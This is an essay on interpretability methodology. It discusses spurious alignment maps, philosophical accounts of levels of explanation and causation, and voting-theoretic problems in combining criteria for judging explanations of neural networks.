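The illusions of Makelov and colleagues are a special case of parasite features. Parasites are spurious because their two directions are causally unrelated. The model may use both directions for other purposes, so a parasite doesn't need a direction that the model ignores entirely or a pathway that is normally dormant. The paper defines "causally unrelated" only informally and gives two sufficient conditions: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or they don't interact in the model's computation. The first condition clearly holds for gender and verb number.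 It is less clear for carrying and addition, where the argument depends on the additional checks.

Geometry alone can't settle such cases, since the two directions that make up h₁ in the absolute-value network are also at right angles.

### Restricting the map to be linear

Requiring the map to be linear rules out the lookup tables in the theorem's proof. The requirement also has some basis in how networks work, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values and so can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the variables they are looking for are linear.

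But the map that made T pass was linear, and so were the parasites, so requiring a linear map doesn't separate them. Allowing only rotations is more restrictive, because a rotation can't amplify a difference. In our addition network, swapping along the direction (1, 1, −1) moves the output only two-thirds as far as T predicts, and no rotation makes T pass exactly. If the inert unit is ten times larger, however, so that h₃ = 10a, we can swap along (1, 1, −0.1), and the output is then 2.995, which rounds to the 3 that T predicts.

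Making h₃ larger doesn't change what the network does, because h₃ has no outgoing weight. So if the map is restricted to rotations, whether T passes can depend on an arbitrary scale. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a corresponding result, that rotations can also find parasites if the groups of inputs are separated widely enough.

### Penalising complicated maps and testing new inputs

Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what a network encodes. Some compared a probe's accuracy with its ability to memorise arbitrary labels, some plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, and others measured the probe by its description length. None of these became the agreed solution.

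For alignment maps, such a plot would at least compare trained and untrained models at each level of complexity, which a single IIA score doesn't do. With an eight-layer map, the trained and untrained Pythia models scored almost the same, but the simplest map that gave a perfect score became simpler as the model learned. The plot wouldn't help with T, whose map takes one short line to write down, or with the carry, whose map was a rotation plus a stretch of two coordinates. A complexity penalty mainly rules out maps that do a lot of computation themselves.

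Testing on new inputs also rules out some maps but not others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found low IIA on the name task when they used names that were not in the training data, which suggests that the nonlinear map had partly memorised names. But the map for T works for all numbers, and the carry map worked on new sums, so both pass this test.

In a third experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used different words for training and testing. They gave Llama descriptions such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" and asked for the overall sentiment. Their map used the topic, food or entertainment, to control the answer. On new nouns and adjectives, swapping between the two topics multiplied the odds of the target answer by 37 on average. The map had learned a rule that generalized to new words, even though the model did not use that rule itself.

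Geiger, Harding and Icard also want an explanation to predict what a network does after further training. In our example, if further training changed h₃ but not h₁ or h₂, the outputs would stay the same and S, the algorithm that first computes a + b, would still fit, but the old map for T would fail.

### Restricting the interventions

We could also count only swaps that leave the network in a state that some input produces. This would exclude the normally dormant pathways in Makelov and colleagues' example, but not our swap for T, which produced the same hidden state, (2, 1, 1), as the input (1, 1, 1). A parasite can likewise put the model in a state that other prompts often produce. The restriction would also keep us from distinguishing mechanisms that differ only in states that no input produces.

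Adding interventions on the network's own units is more useful. Setting h₃ to zero has no effect on the output, which S predicts because it doesn't use h₃. T can describe this result only as two changes that happen to cancel, with a falling to zero and t rising by the same amount. Removing the carry plane from Llama similarly tested whether the model needed the structure identified using the map.

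This argument for S assumes that changing a single unit is a more basic intervention than changing u₁ or u₂. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) makes the role of this assumption precise for explanations in which each variable corresponds to its own block of coordinates. Changing the coordinates within a block in any reversible way preserves every explanation built on those blocks, and so does rearranging the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of which block each belongs to. Any change that mixes blocks destroys at least one explanation, although it may leave others intact.

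They illustrate this with two bits, x₁ and x₂, each its own block. Let y₁ be 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they are the same, and let y₂ = x₂. This change is reversible. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting one coordinate to a fixed value, and reading x₁ requires both new coordinates.

The same thing happens in the addition network. The unit h₁, which S uses to store a + b, equals u₁ + u₂ − u₃ in the new coordinates, so it is spread over all three. S and T are therefore rival explanations rather than one explanation in two notations. This gives researchers who count explanations a clear test of whether two maps differ only in notation.

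In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues identified matching blocks in separately trained autoencoders. They designed edits for one autoencoder and transferred them to four others, with results close to the intended ones (a normalised squared error of at most 0.012). They had excluded six others that didn't reconstruct the data well enough.

The theorem starts from blocks and an explanation that someone has already chosen. S fits the addition network and T doesn't if the blocks are h₁, h₂ and h₃, but the reverse is true if they are u₁, u₂ and u₃. To reject T, a researcher needs a separate reason to start from the original units, such as the fact that removing h₃ doesn't change what the network computes.

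## Levels of explanation in the philosophy of science

We could explain the addition network by describing its units h₁, h₂ and h₃ or the transistors in the computer that runs it, or by saying only that it adds three numbers. These descriptions differ in how detailed they are, and philosophers of science have long argued about how much detail an explanation should have. They call this the problem of choosing a level of explanation.

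### A square peg and a round hole

Putnam (1973) gave the best-known example in *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*. A board has a square hole and a round hole, each 1 inch across. A rigid square peg slightly less than 1 inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why, since the peg's diagonal is about 1.4 inches, which is too long for the round hole. The same explanation applies whether the peg is steel or wood.

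In principle, someone could also deduce the result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this deduction would explain the result, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features of a situation, and the deduction buries them in irrelevant information.

Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, objects that someone could call the deduction an explanation and merely deny that it is a revealing one. Putnam was also arguing against reductionism, the doctrine that the laws of sciences like psychology can be reduced to those of physics. Lugg points out that a reduction only needs the higher-level laws to be derivable, so it can succeed even if the derivation helps no one. This seems right, but it doesn't undermine Putnam's point about explanation, which also applies to a printout of a network's weights. However, Putnam's example doesn't show how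 to find the relevant features when we don't already have something like geometry to work with.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation in the book *Vision* (1982). The first is the task, or what a system computes and why. The second is the algorithm, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The third is the implementation, or the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A cash register's task is addition. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from right to left and carry, and its implementation might be gears or transistors. Marr thought that studying only neurons would not explain vision, just as studying only feathers would not explain flight.

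Feucht and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B fit this scheme well. The task is to find the month six months after August, the algorithm is to add and then convert the sum to a month, and the implementation includes the 28 neurons that do much of the adding.

Marr's higher levels are supposed to be independent of implementation. According to *Marr's Three Levels*, this means roughly that the higher-level process would account for the behaviour however the system implemented it. The claim depends on an idealisation in which we consider only each part's normal inputs and outputs, not its internal structure.

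The idealisation fails when parts behave abnormally. If a gear slips, the rules of addition don't explain the wrong total. Likewise, we can't tell from an algorithm which attention head will compensate when a researcher removes another. A defender of Marr can reasonably reply that a breakdown is a separate thing to explain and needs a different level of explanation. But interpretability researchers test their explanations largely by disrupting parts of a model, so they can rarely ignore the implementation for long.

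The scheme also gives no basis for choosing between two explanations at the same level. For example, S and T, the two ways to add three numbers, are both algorithms for the same task.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Another tradition explains a phenomenon by its mechanism, a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how such mechanisms can be nested. An account of a brain circuit may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, but a smaller mechanism, in which ion channels open and close, produces that firing. On this view there is no fixed number of levels, and no level is more mechanistic than the others.

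The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. In the absolute-value network, h₁ passes this test because removing it on the input 3 changes the output, and giving the network −2 instead changes h₁.

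The inert unit h₃ in the addition network fails Craver's test. It changes with the input a, but setting it to another value has no effect on the output. This doesn't give us the reason we wanted for rejecting T, which fits the network only in the coordinates u₁, u₂ and u₃, because T uses only u₁ and u₂, and both pass. The coordinate u₂ always equals h₃, but changing u₂ while holding u₁ and u₃ fixed also changes h₁, and with it the output. Whether the same quantity passes therefore depends on which other quantities we hold fixed.

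Woodward raises a different objection in *Downward Causation and Levels*. The voltage across a neuron's membrane affects how well its ion channels conduct, and the currents through the channels change the voltage. The two seem to satisfy Craver's test, which would make them a mechanism and its component. Woodward thinks they are related by ordinary cause and effect in both directions. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed that the voltage affects the channels by using a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value while researchers observe the channels. Other interventions can change the channels while the clamp keeps the voltage fixed.

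Woodward proposes that two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect if we could set them to any combination of their values. Voltage and conductance meet this condition, but a sum and its terms don't, since h₁ + h₂ must be 3 when h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0.

A defender of Craver could reply that the behaviour to be explained is the neuron's firing, and that the voltage and the channels are both parts of the mechanism for it. This saves the example, but only by specifying more carefully what we are explaining.

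### If the lower level fixes everything

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher levels may have no causal role of their own. *Determination, realization and mental causation* asks how mental properties can bring about physical effects if the physical states that realise them are already sufficient. For example, if a brain state guarantees that your arm will rise, your decision to raise it seems to add nothing.

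The argument relies on the exclusion principle that X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X guarantee that outcome. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo states this principle and illustrates it with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in a cupola at dawn and orders the town to wake up. Clocks ring and people get up, but they would have done so without his orders.

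The same argument applies to networks. The activations in a layer together determine the output, so "the sum" or "the month" seems to have nothing left to cause. But an interpretability researcher who accepts this argument would also have to accept that the transistors' voltages exclude the activations as causes, and that physics excludes the transistors.

Yablo replies that the higher-level cause isn't distinct from the lower-level one in the way the principle requires. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck only at red targets and sees a scarlet one. The target's being scarlet guarantees that the pigeon pecks, but its being red is still relevant, because being red is part of being scarlet.

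Yablo also argues that red is the better candidate for the cause. The argument uses a relation called screening off:

x screens off y from an effect e if, had x occurred without y, e would still have occurred.

A cause c is proportional to its effect e if no part of c screens c off, and c screens off everything that has c as a part. In the pigeon example, if the target had been red but not scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If the target had been coloured but not red, the pigeon would not have pecked, so being coloured doesn't screen off red. Scarlet is therefore too specific to be proportional to the pecking, and being coloured is too general.

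*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that mental states are not related to brain states as red is to scarlet. For example, different shades of a colour exclude each other, but the paper argues that the physical states underlying a mental state do not. The objection has less force for networks, because the hidden states (3, 5) and (8, 0) exclude each other and both are ways for h₁ + h₂ to be 8.

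Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raised a more general objection. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that X being 3 caused Y to be 6. Yablo's condition implies that this is false, because the cause would have to be "X is 3 or 22". Thomas Bontly argued that proportionality reflects how people use language, not what causation is.

In *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021), Woodward accepts Shapiro and Sober's example and replies that proportionality is a matter of degree. A causal claim can describe a dependence that doesn't exist, as when someone says that any coloured target would make the pigeon peck, or it can leave out one that does. "Scarlet caused the pecking" leaves out what happens with other shades of red, so it is less informative than "red caused the pecking", but it isn't false.

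### When lower-level detail makes no further difference

Woodward holds an interventionist view of causation, in which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changes X would also change Y. An explanation uses such relationships to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

This might seem to favour the lowest level, since more detail answers more questions. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, introduced a condition under which we lose nothing by leaving the detail out. Let L be the detailed variables, such as the activations of all the neurons in a layer, and let U be a coarser variable that we can calculate from L. Let E be the effect we want to explain, and write E(l) for its value after an intervention sets L to l. Then L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given U, if

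E(l) = E(l′) whenever U(l) = U(l′).

Once we fix U, E doesn't depend on which of the matching lower-level states the system is in. Both L and U must also make some difference to E. Otherwise, if nothing influenced E, any variable would meet the condition.

Temperature is Woodward's main example. Describing the position and momentum of every molecule in a gas can take more than 10²⁴ numbers. But almost all molecular arrangements with the same temperature, in the same container, have the same effect on pressure. Chemists similarly need only a few facts about an atom's nucleus, such as its mass and charge. There would be no stable atoms if the forces inside the nucleus were very different, but for a given mass and charge, those forces make no further difference to most chemical behaviour.

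We can check the condition on the absolute-value network. L is the hidden state (h₁, h₂), and E is the output. Two candidates for U are the sum, s = h₁ + h₂, and the larger of the two values, m.

| Hidden state | Sum s | Larger value m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3, 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Any two states with equal sums, such as the first two, have the same output. So given s, the separate values of h₁ and h₂ don't affect the output. The last two states have the same m but different outputs, so m fails. But if we consider only states that some input produces, s and m are always equal, and both pass. The result therefore depends on which interventions we allow.

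Whether the sum s is enough to explain an output also depends on which output we want to explain. Suppose we give the network a second output equal to h₁ − h₂, which is x. The inputs 3 and −3 have the same s, but the second output is 3 for one and −3 for the other. The sum is therefore enough to explain the first output but not the second. Woodward similarly points out that pressure and temperature aren't enough to explain a gas's specific heat, which requires quantum mechanics.

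When U fails the condition, an intervention on it is ambiguous. For example, the effect of raising total cholesterol on the heart depends on which kind of cholesterol is raised. Causal abstraction rules out this ambiguity for the interventions it covers. If two interventions on a network correspond to the same intervention on the algorithm, they must lead to the same state of the algorithm.

Real systems often meet the condition only approximately. Woodward allows for this, for instance by requiring only that U account for most of the variation in E that L accounts for, or that the condition hold for the states most likely to occur. *Autonomy generalised* builds on this idea and allows a higher level to be partly autonomous, so that some lower-level details matter and others don't.

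Woodward's conclusion is more modest than Putnam's or Yablo's. Conditional irrelevance makes it permissible to use the higher level, but a lower-level explanation wouldn't be worse if we could produce one. Often we can't. Some models of a single neuron divide it into as many as 1,000 compartments to explain the behaviour of its branches, but nobody can combine these into a tractable model of the whole neuron. Hodgkin and Huxley's model ignores the neuron's spatial structure and still explains the overall shape of its electrical pulse. We need such a model because of our limits, but whether one is available depends on the neuron.

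### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism can't identify the right level of explanation because it allows almost anything as a variable. Woodward had earlier defined proportionality as, in effect, a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. If a pigeon pecks only at red things, the variable red/not-red matches peck/not-peck. But a variable whose only two values are "scarlet" and "cyan" also matches, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the definition gives no reason to prefer red/not-red.

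An obvious repair is to require that the variable cover all the ways the effect might come about, but this makes explanations too broad. The requirement does rule out scarlet/cyan, which leaves out crimson and green. But the pigeon might also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain, so we would have to prefer a variable with the values "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these". Similarly, we would have to explain a fall in the number of rabbits by "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake", which no ecologist would accept when the cause was foxes.

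As one more repair, Franklin-Hall considers preferring relationships that hold under a wide range of background conditions. The long list does badly by this standard because each item has its own conditions. A red target causes pecking only if there is light, for example, and food might do so only if the pigeon can smell it. But we can add these conditions to the list, as in "red target and light, or food and moving air". The resulting variable satisfies every requirement, but we learn little more from it than that something happened that makes pigeons peck.

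Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the long list omits information that "red" provides. If the pigeon pecked because the target was red, then changing only the colour would have prevented the pecking. From the list, we can infer what would have happened with no red target, no food and no tickling, but not whether changing the colour alone would have been enough, because the list is consistent with someone also tickling the pigeon. Moving from scarlet/cyan to red/not-red loses no such information, since every change from scarlet to cyan is also a change from red to not-red.

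This is a good answer for single events. But Blanchard sees no similar objection to the long list when the question is general, such as why pigeons peck. Interpretability researchers usually ask general questions. They want to know how a network computes absolute values, not only why it gave 3 on one occasion.

The variables problem is easy to reproduce in a network. For any layer, we can define U as the output that the rest of the network will produce from the layer's current state. Given U, no other fact about the layer can make a difference to the output, so U always satisfies conditional irrelevance. But saying "the output was 8 because the layer was in a state that leads to 8" is no better than saying, like the doctor Molière mocked, that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

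In the absolute-value network, this variable is s. It is informative because we can define it by a short rule, h₁ + h₂, which shows how the neurons combine. A large network may have no such rule. We can therefore use conditional irrelevance to show that a variable leaves out nothing relevant to an effect, but not that it explains the effect.

Franklin-Hall suggests two kinds of further restriction. A metaphysical restriction would allow only variables that correspond to "natural" properties, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, but it is hard to identify those properties without copying whatever scientists already use. A pragmatic restriction, such as the philosopher John Campbell's, would prefer variables that people can manipulate. This favours psychology over neuroscience, because we can change someone's behaviour by talking to them. Campbell's restriction would do little to narrow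 the choice in a neural network, because software can set any direction as easily as a single neuron.

### Reduction and pluralism

Reductionists think that the higher levels ultimately follow from the lowest. Many philosophers thought multiple realisation was a problem for this view, since the same psychological state might occur in very different physical systems. Richardson disagrees, using the reduction of Mendelian genetics to molecular genetics as a parallel.

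Putnam also argued that higher-level laws depend on conditions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. The laws of a capitalist economy, for example, don't follow from the microstructure of brains. Lugg replies that even reductions everyone accepts depend on such conditions. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow approximately from Newton's only if we add that the sun is much heavier than the planets and that they are all far apart. The pressure of a gas depends on its container as well as its molecules.

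A neural network's outputs follow from its weights, but some descriptions of the network also depend on which states it enters. For example, "picks the larger" gives the absolute-value network's output only because no input turns on both hidden neurons, which the weights from the hidden layer to the output don't guarantee.

Reduction in this sense doesn't make the higher level dispensable. Woodward calls a theory autonomous if it can account for its subject without information from another level. If psychology followed entirely from a true theory of the brain, it would be adequate as it stands, and therefore autonomous. If it needed constant correction from neuroscience, it would be neither reducible nor autonomous. So a researcher can hold both that everything a language model does follows from its weights and that "adds, then converts to a month" is a good explanation that needs little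 information about neurons.

Pluralists go further and deny that any one level is best for every purpose. Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* presents a debate that is still open. One chapter discusses how reductionists should respond to arguments from multiple scales, and another argues that antireductionism has outgrown the idea of levels. Pluralism fits with conditional irrelevance, because a variable can be sufficient for one effect and not for another. It also fits Dennett's view that two observers can find different real patterns in the same data.

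Even under pluralism, two descriptions are rivals if they predict different results for the same intervention. They are compatible if we can translate both into claims about the same lower-level states and those claims never conflict. "The neuron fires" and "its ion channels open and close" are compatible because the second describes how the first happens. "Llama adds 6 and 8" is compatible with a correct account of how the 28 neurons do it for the same reason. But it is a rival to "Llama moves six places around a circle of months", because the two predict different results when researchers move the activation into an ordinary sum.

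Descriptions with different amounts of detail can also be rivals. "Picks the larger" is less detailed than a list of the network's weights, but the two conflict when both neurons are on. To keep "picks the larger", someone has to limit it to the states that inputs produce, and it then no longer competes with "adds" as an account of how the hidden units combine.

### Is there one true decomposition?

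Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to interpretability. They observe that researchers often write as if a network had one correct set of parts, for example when they say they aim to find its "true" features or carve it at its joints. Williams and colleagues argue that this is an assumption and that it affects how researchers interpret their results.

Williams and colleagues' main example is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into narrower ones. On a pluralist view, both dictionaries may be right, although researchers often treat splitting as a problem because they don't know which one is. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context, so the best one for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

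Conditional irrelevance makes this suggestion testable. Suppose a small dictionary has one direction for the letter P, and a larger one has separate directions for P at the start of a name and P in an abbreviation. We could switch a model between the two narrow features while keeping the broad one active. If its prediction of the next letter doesn't change, the broad feature is enough to explain that prediction. If its use of capital letters changes, we need the narrow features to explain that. The two dictionaries would then be compatible descriptions at different levels.

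This defence doesn't cover some disagreements between dictionaries, such as those that arise when two autoencoders of the same size learn different directions because they had different random starting points. Neither dictionary is more detailed than the other, so the difference isn't one of level. There may still be a translation between them, but unless someone finds it, pluralism could become an excuse for accepting whatever a method produces.

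Researchers tend to start with a favourite unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, and assume that the phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gives promising results. Hu and colleagues, who argue that the field needs a logic of inference, offer some protection against this by recommending that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They ask researchers to specify what they want to explain precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation would explain it, and then to look for evidence at neighbouring levels.

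Researchers who find a neuron that responds to some property can check whether the rest of the layer also carries that information. Neuroscientists did this in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and could still decode what an animal's task involved after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. In artificial networks, how selectively a neuron responds has sometimes been a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. But other researchers have found single neurons with recognisable meanings that do affect behaviour, so neurons aren't always the wrong unit. Conversely, researchers who find a pattern across a population of neurons can check whether a few of them are enough to produce the behaviour.

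Hu and colleagues also suggest revisiting the choice of unit at the end of an investigation to see which parts of the explanation stay the same under different conditions. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even though the components implementing it changed. This is evidence that the algorithm, rather than the components, is the right level for explaining what those models have in common.

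On its own, however, this test has the same weakness as the requirements that Franklin-Hall criticises. The description most likely to remain stable across a set of successful models is that they all give the right answer, which is what the researchers set out to explain. Stability is more useful for comparing explanations of how the models get the answer. Even then, a researcher who wants to repair one model may need to know about the components that differ from those in the other models.

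## Combining criteria that disagree

One framework may compress a network best while another best predicts the effects of interventions. A researcher who cares about both needs a way to combine the criteria. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in choosing between scientific theories.

### Kuhn's five virtues

Thomas Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy (its consequences agree with observations), consistency (it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories), scope (it covers more than the facts it was designed to explain), simplicity (it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated), and fruitfulness (it leads scientists to new phenomena or relationships).

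Kuhn thought scientists share these criteria but can reasonably apply them differently, partly because each is imprecise. For example, Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's in only one sense. It needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the general pattern of planetary motion, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

The criteria also conflict. Copernicus's moving earth contradicted the accepted explanation of how stones fall, so consistency favoured Ptolemy. Even accuracy alone can favour different theories, depending on which facts are considered. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory didn't, but it could explain why metals are more alike than the ores they come from.

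Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that imprecision is also a problem of weighting. We can split simplicity into "fewer circles" and "less calculation", each of which is clear, and then ask how much each should count. According to Kuhn, no neutral algorithm determines these weights. Two scientists can agree on how well each theory meets every criterion, but weight the criteria differently and choose different theories without either being irrational.

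### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend Kuhn's list into a framework for judging explanations of neural networks. They add virtues from Bayesian accounts of explanation, which use probabilities, and from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that good explanations are hard to vary. They also draw on the nomological account of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in which scientists explain something by deducing it from general laws.

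Let E be an explanation and x₁ to xₙ the observations, with x standing for all of them together. Then

accuracy = P(x | E),

precision = average of log P(x | E),

unification = average of log [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

We average over the data we would expect if E were true. A precise explanation rules out most possible results in advance, and a unifying one predicts the observations better together than one at a time.

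Suppose a researcher plans to remove some neurons from a language model and see whether this changes its answers to two questions, one about months and one about weekdays. Under one explanation, the questions use separate mechanisms, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of involving those neurons, so every combination of results has probability ¼. Under another, both questions use the same mechanism, so either both answers change or neither does, with probability ½ each. Each answer on its own still has a 50 per cent chance of changing, so the unification of the shared mechanism is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit, compared with 0 for the separate mechanisms.

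If an explanation predicts every observation with certainty, all the probabilities in this formula are 1 and the explanation's unification is 0. Exact descriptions of a network all predict with certainty, so we can't use the formula to judge which of two is more unified.

The framework's three measures of simplicity are the ones from the discussion of compression: entities, bits and program length. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

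log P(x | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. Someone who scores an explanation on compression and again on being hard to vary is therefore largely counting the same thing twice. The difference is that compression compares an explanation with all its rivals, while this test compares it only with its close variants.

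Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. We could replace Demeter with another goddess and keep every prediction, but changing the details of the modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, would change what it predicts. The formula only partly captures this difference, because the myth gets the same score with either goddess. The myth fails only if ties count against it, but then a good theory would also fail if it could be rewritten with different symbols.

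Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four approaches to interpretability. One of them, clustering, sorts inputs or activations into groups and represents each group with a typical member.

| Approach | Causal mechanism | General laws | A weakness they identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Poor | May predict new cases badly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderate | Poor | Researchers can keep adding directions without a clear reason |
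| Circuits | Good | Poor | Circuits for related tasks remain separate |
| Compact proofs | Good | Moderate | Nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned all these ratings by judgement, using written descriptions of what counts as good, moderate or poor, and didn't calculate any from the formulas. The ratings reflect how much an approach takes a virtue into account, not whether a particular explanation has it. An approach gets the top mark for simplicity, for example, if it measures explanations in bits or by program length. So the ratings can't settle the dispute over group multiplication that the paper uses to introduce the problem. The paper singles out compact proofs as promising because they take many of the virtues into account. Jaburi helped develop those proofs, so ratings from other people would be useful.

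### Explaining more with less

The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. The kinetic theory of gases, for instance, derives several gas laws from the mechanics of molecules. Friedman's proposal requires a way to count independent facts, since anyone can join two unrelated laws with "and" and call the result one law. In 1981 Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. On his view, a theory unifies phenomena if scientists can derive many different conclusions by using a few strict patterns repeatedly.

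Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers neglect unification by mostly studying one circuit at a time and rarely asking how circuits fit together. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how they evolved. One exception is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. There is evidence that models reuse induction heads in many tasks.

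Circuits can also have the problem with "and". For example, a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B covered both arithmetic and the box questions. By contrast, Feucht and colleagues' account of how the model adds months is unifying in Kitcher's sense, and they tested whether ordinary sums share the mechanism.

### A majority that runs in a circle

Suppose three frameworks, A, B and C, describe the same network, and their order from best to worst is:

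- by compression: A, B, C
- by faithfulness: B, C, A
- by prediction of interventions: C, A, B

A beats B on two of the three criteria, compression and interventions. B beats C on compression and faithfulness, and C beats A on faithfulness and interventions. So if we let the majority of criteria decide, A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone who compares two frameworks and then compares the winner with the third can make any framework win by choosing which pair to compare first. C wins if they start with A and B, and A wins if they start with B and C.

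We could instead give two points for first place and one for second. The three frameworks then tie with three points each. But suppose A overtakes C on faithfulness while staying behind B. A now has four points and B still has three, so A beats B overall even though their order hasn't changed on any criterion.

Okasha argues that these difficulties are unavoidable, using a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. A rule takes the criteria's rankings and returns one overall ranking, possibly with ties. It seems reasonable to require that:

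- the rule works for every possible set of rankings;
- if one theory is better than another by every criterion, it is better overall;
- the overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two;
- no single criterion always decides.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to weigh the criteria and no neutral way to choose between them, whereas Arrow's theorem implies that no way of combining the criteria is acceptable. With only two frameworks, the theorem doesn't apply, and a simple majority of criteria meets all four conditions.

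### Which rankings can occur

In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) rejects Arrow's requirement that the rule work for every set of rankings, because new data can change which of two theories fits better but not which is simpler. In Morreau's toy model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, the requirement covers more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, of which at most 511 can occur.

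In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepts this criticism but points out that Arrow's result also holds for many smaller collections of rankings. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* reports a later proof that Morreau's restriction does avoid the impossibility.

Morreau's reply works well for a single network, because the lengths of A, B and C are then fixed, as are their scores on any fixed set of tests. But researchers want a rule they can use on many networks, and A might be the shortest description of one network and the longest of another. Morreau proves a related theorem that applies to such cases. If the criteria rank different theories in enough different ways, no rule can treat all theories alike, prefer one theory to another whenever every criterion does, and avoid letting one criterion always decide.

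### Using more than the order

Okasha prefers a different solution, which the economist Amartya Sen developed for social choice. Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another, and Arrow's result depends on this loss of information. Putting numbers on each criterion avoids the result only if the numbers allow some comparison between criteria, such as "10 per cent less scope but 15 per cent more accurate".

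Some statistical methods, including Bayesian inference, the Akaike criterion and description length, already use such comparisons. Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives the evidence. The Akaike criterion subtracts the number of adjustable parameters from the logarithm of the probability a model gives the data. But many rules can combine numbers without violating Arrow's other conditions, so solving Arrow's problem may return us to Kuhn's problem of choosing among many acceptable rules.

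In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) suggests that scientists grade each theory on each criterion, using grades such as "good" or "fair", and compare the median grades. In an invented example, an astronomer gives Ptolemy's theory "good", "good" and "fair", and Copernicus's "very good", "good" and "bad". Both medians are "good", and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie because its grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins. The method needs less precise information than a numerical score, but "good" still has to mean the same thing for simplicity as for accuracy.

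### Choosing between A, B and C

The following invented scores fit the rankings above.

| Framework | Bits saved compared with listing the weights | Faithfulness | Interventions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 90% |

If we multiply the scores, A comes first with 0.378, followed by B with 0.315 and C with 0.288. For Boyer-Kassem's method, we could grade scores of 85 per cent or more as "excellent", 65 or more as "good", 45 or more as "fair" and anything lower as "poor". A and B would then tie, with one "excellent", one "good" and one "fair" each, and C would come last because it is "poor" on compression.

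Another option is to set a minimum on one criterion and rank the frameworks that meet it on another, as Gauderis and colleagues do with error and complexity. If we require 75 per cent faithfulness and then choose the shortest description, we choose B. If we require 80 per cent on interventions, only C is left. This method is easy to state and check, but someone has to justify the threshold.

We could also refuse to trade one criterion against another, and reject a framework only if some rival scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. A, B and C are all on it, since each is best at something. A fourth framework with scores of 30, 75 and 80 per cent would not be, because C is better on every criterion. The frontier is good for eliminating bad options, but it also includes a printout of the weights, which scores 100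 per cent on the other two criteria despite saving no bits.

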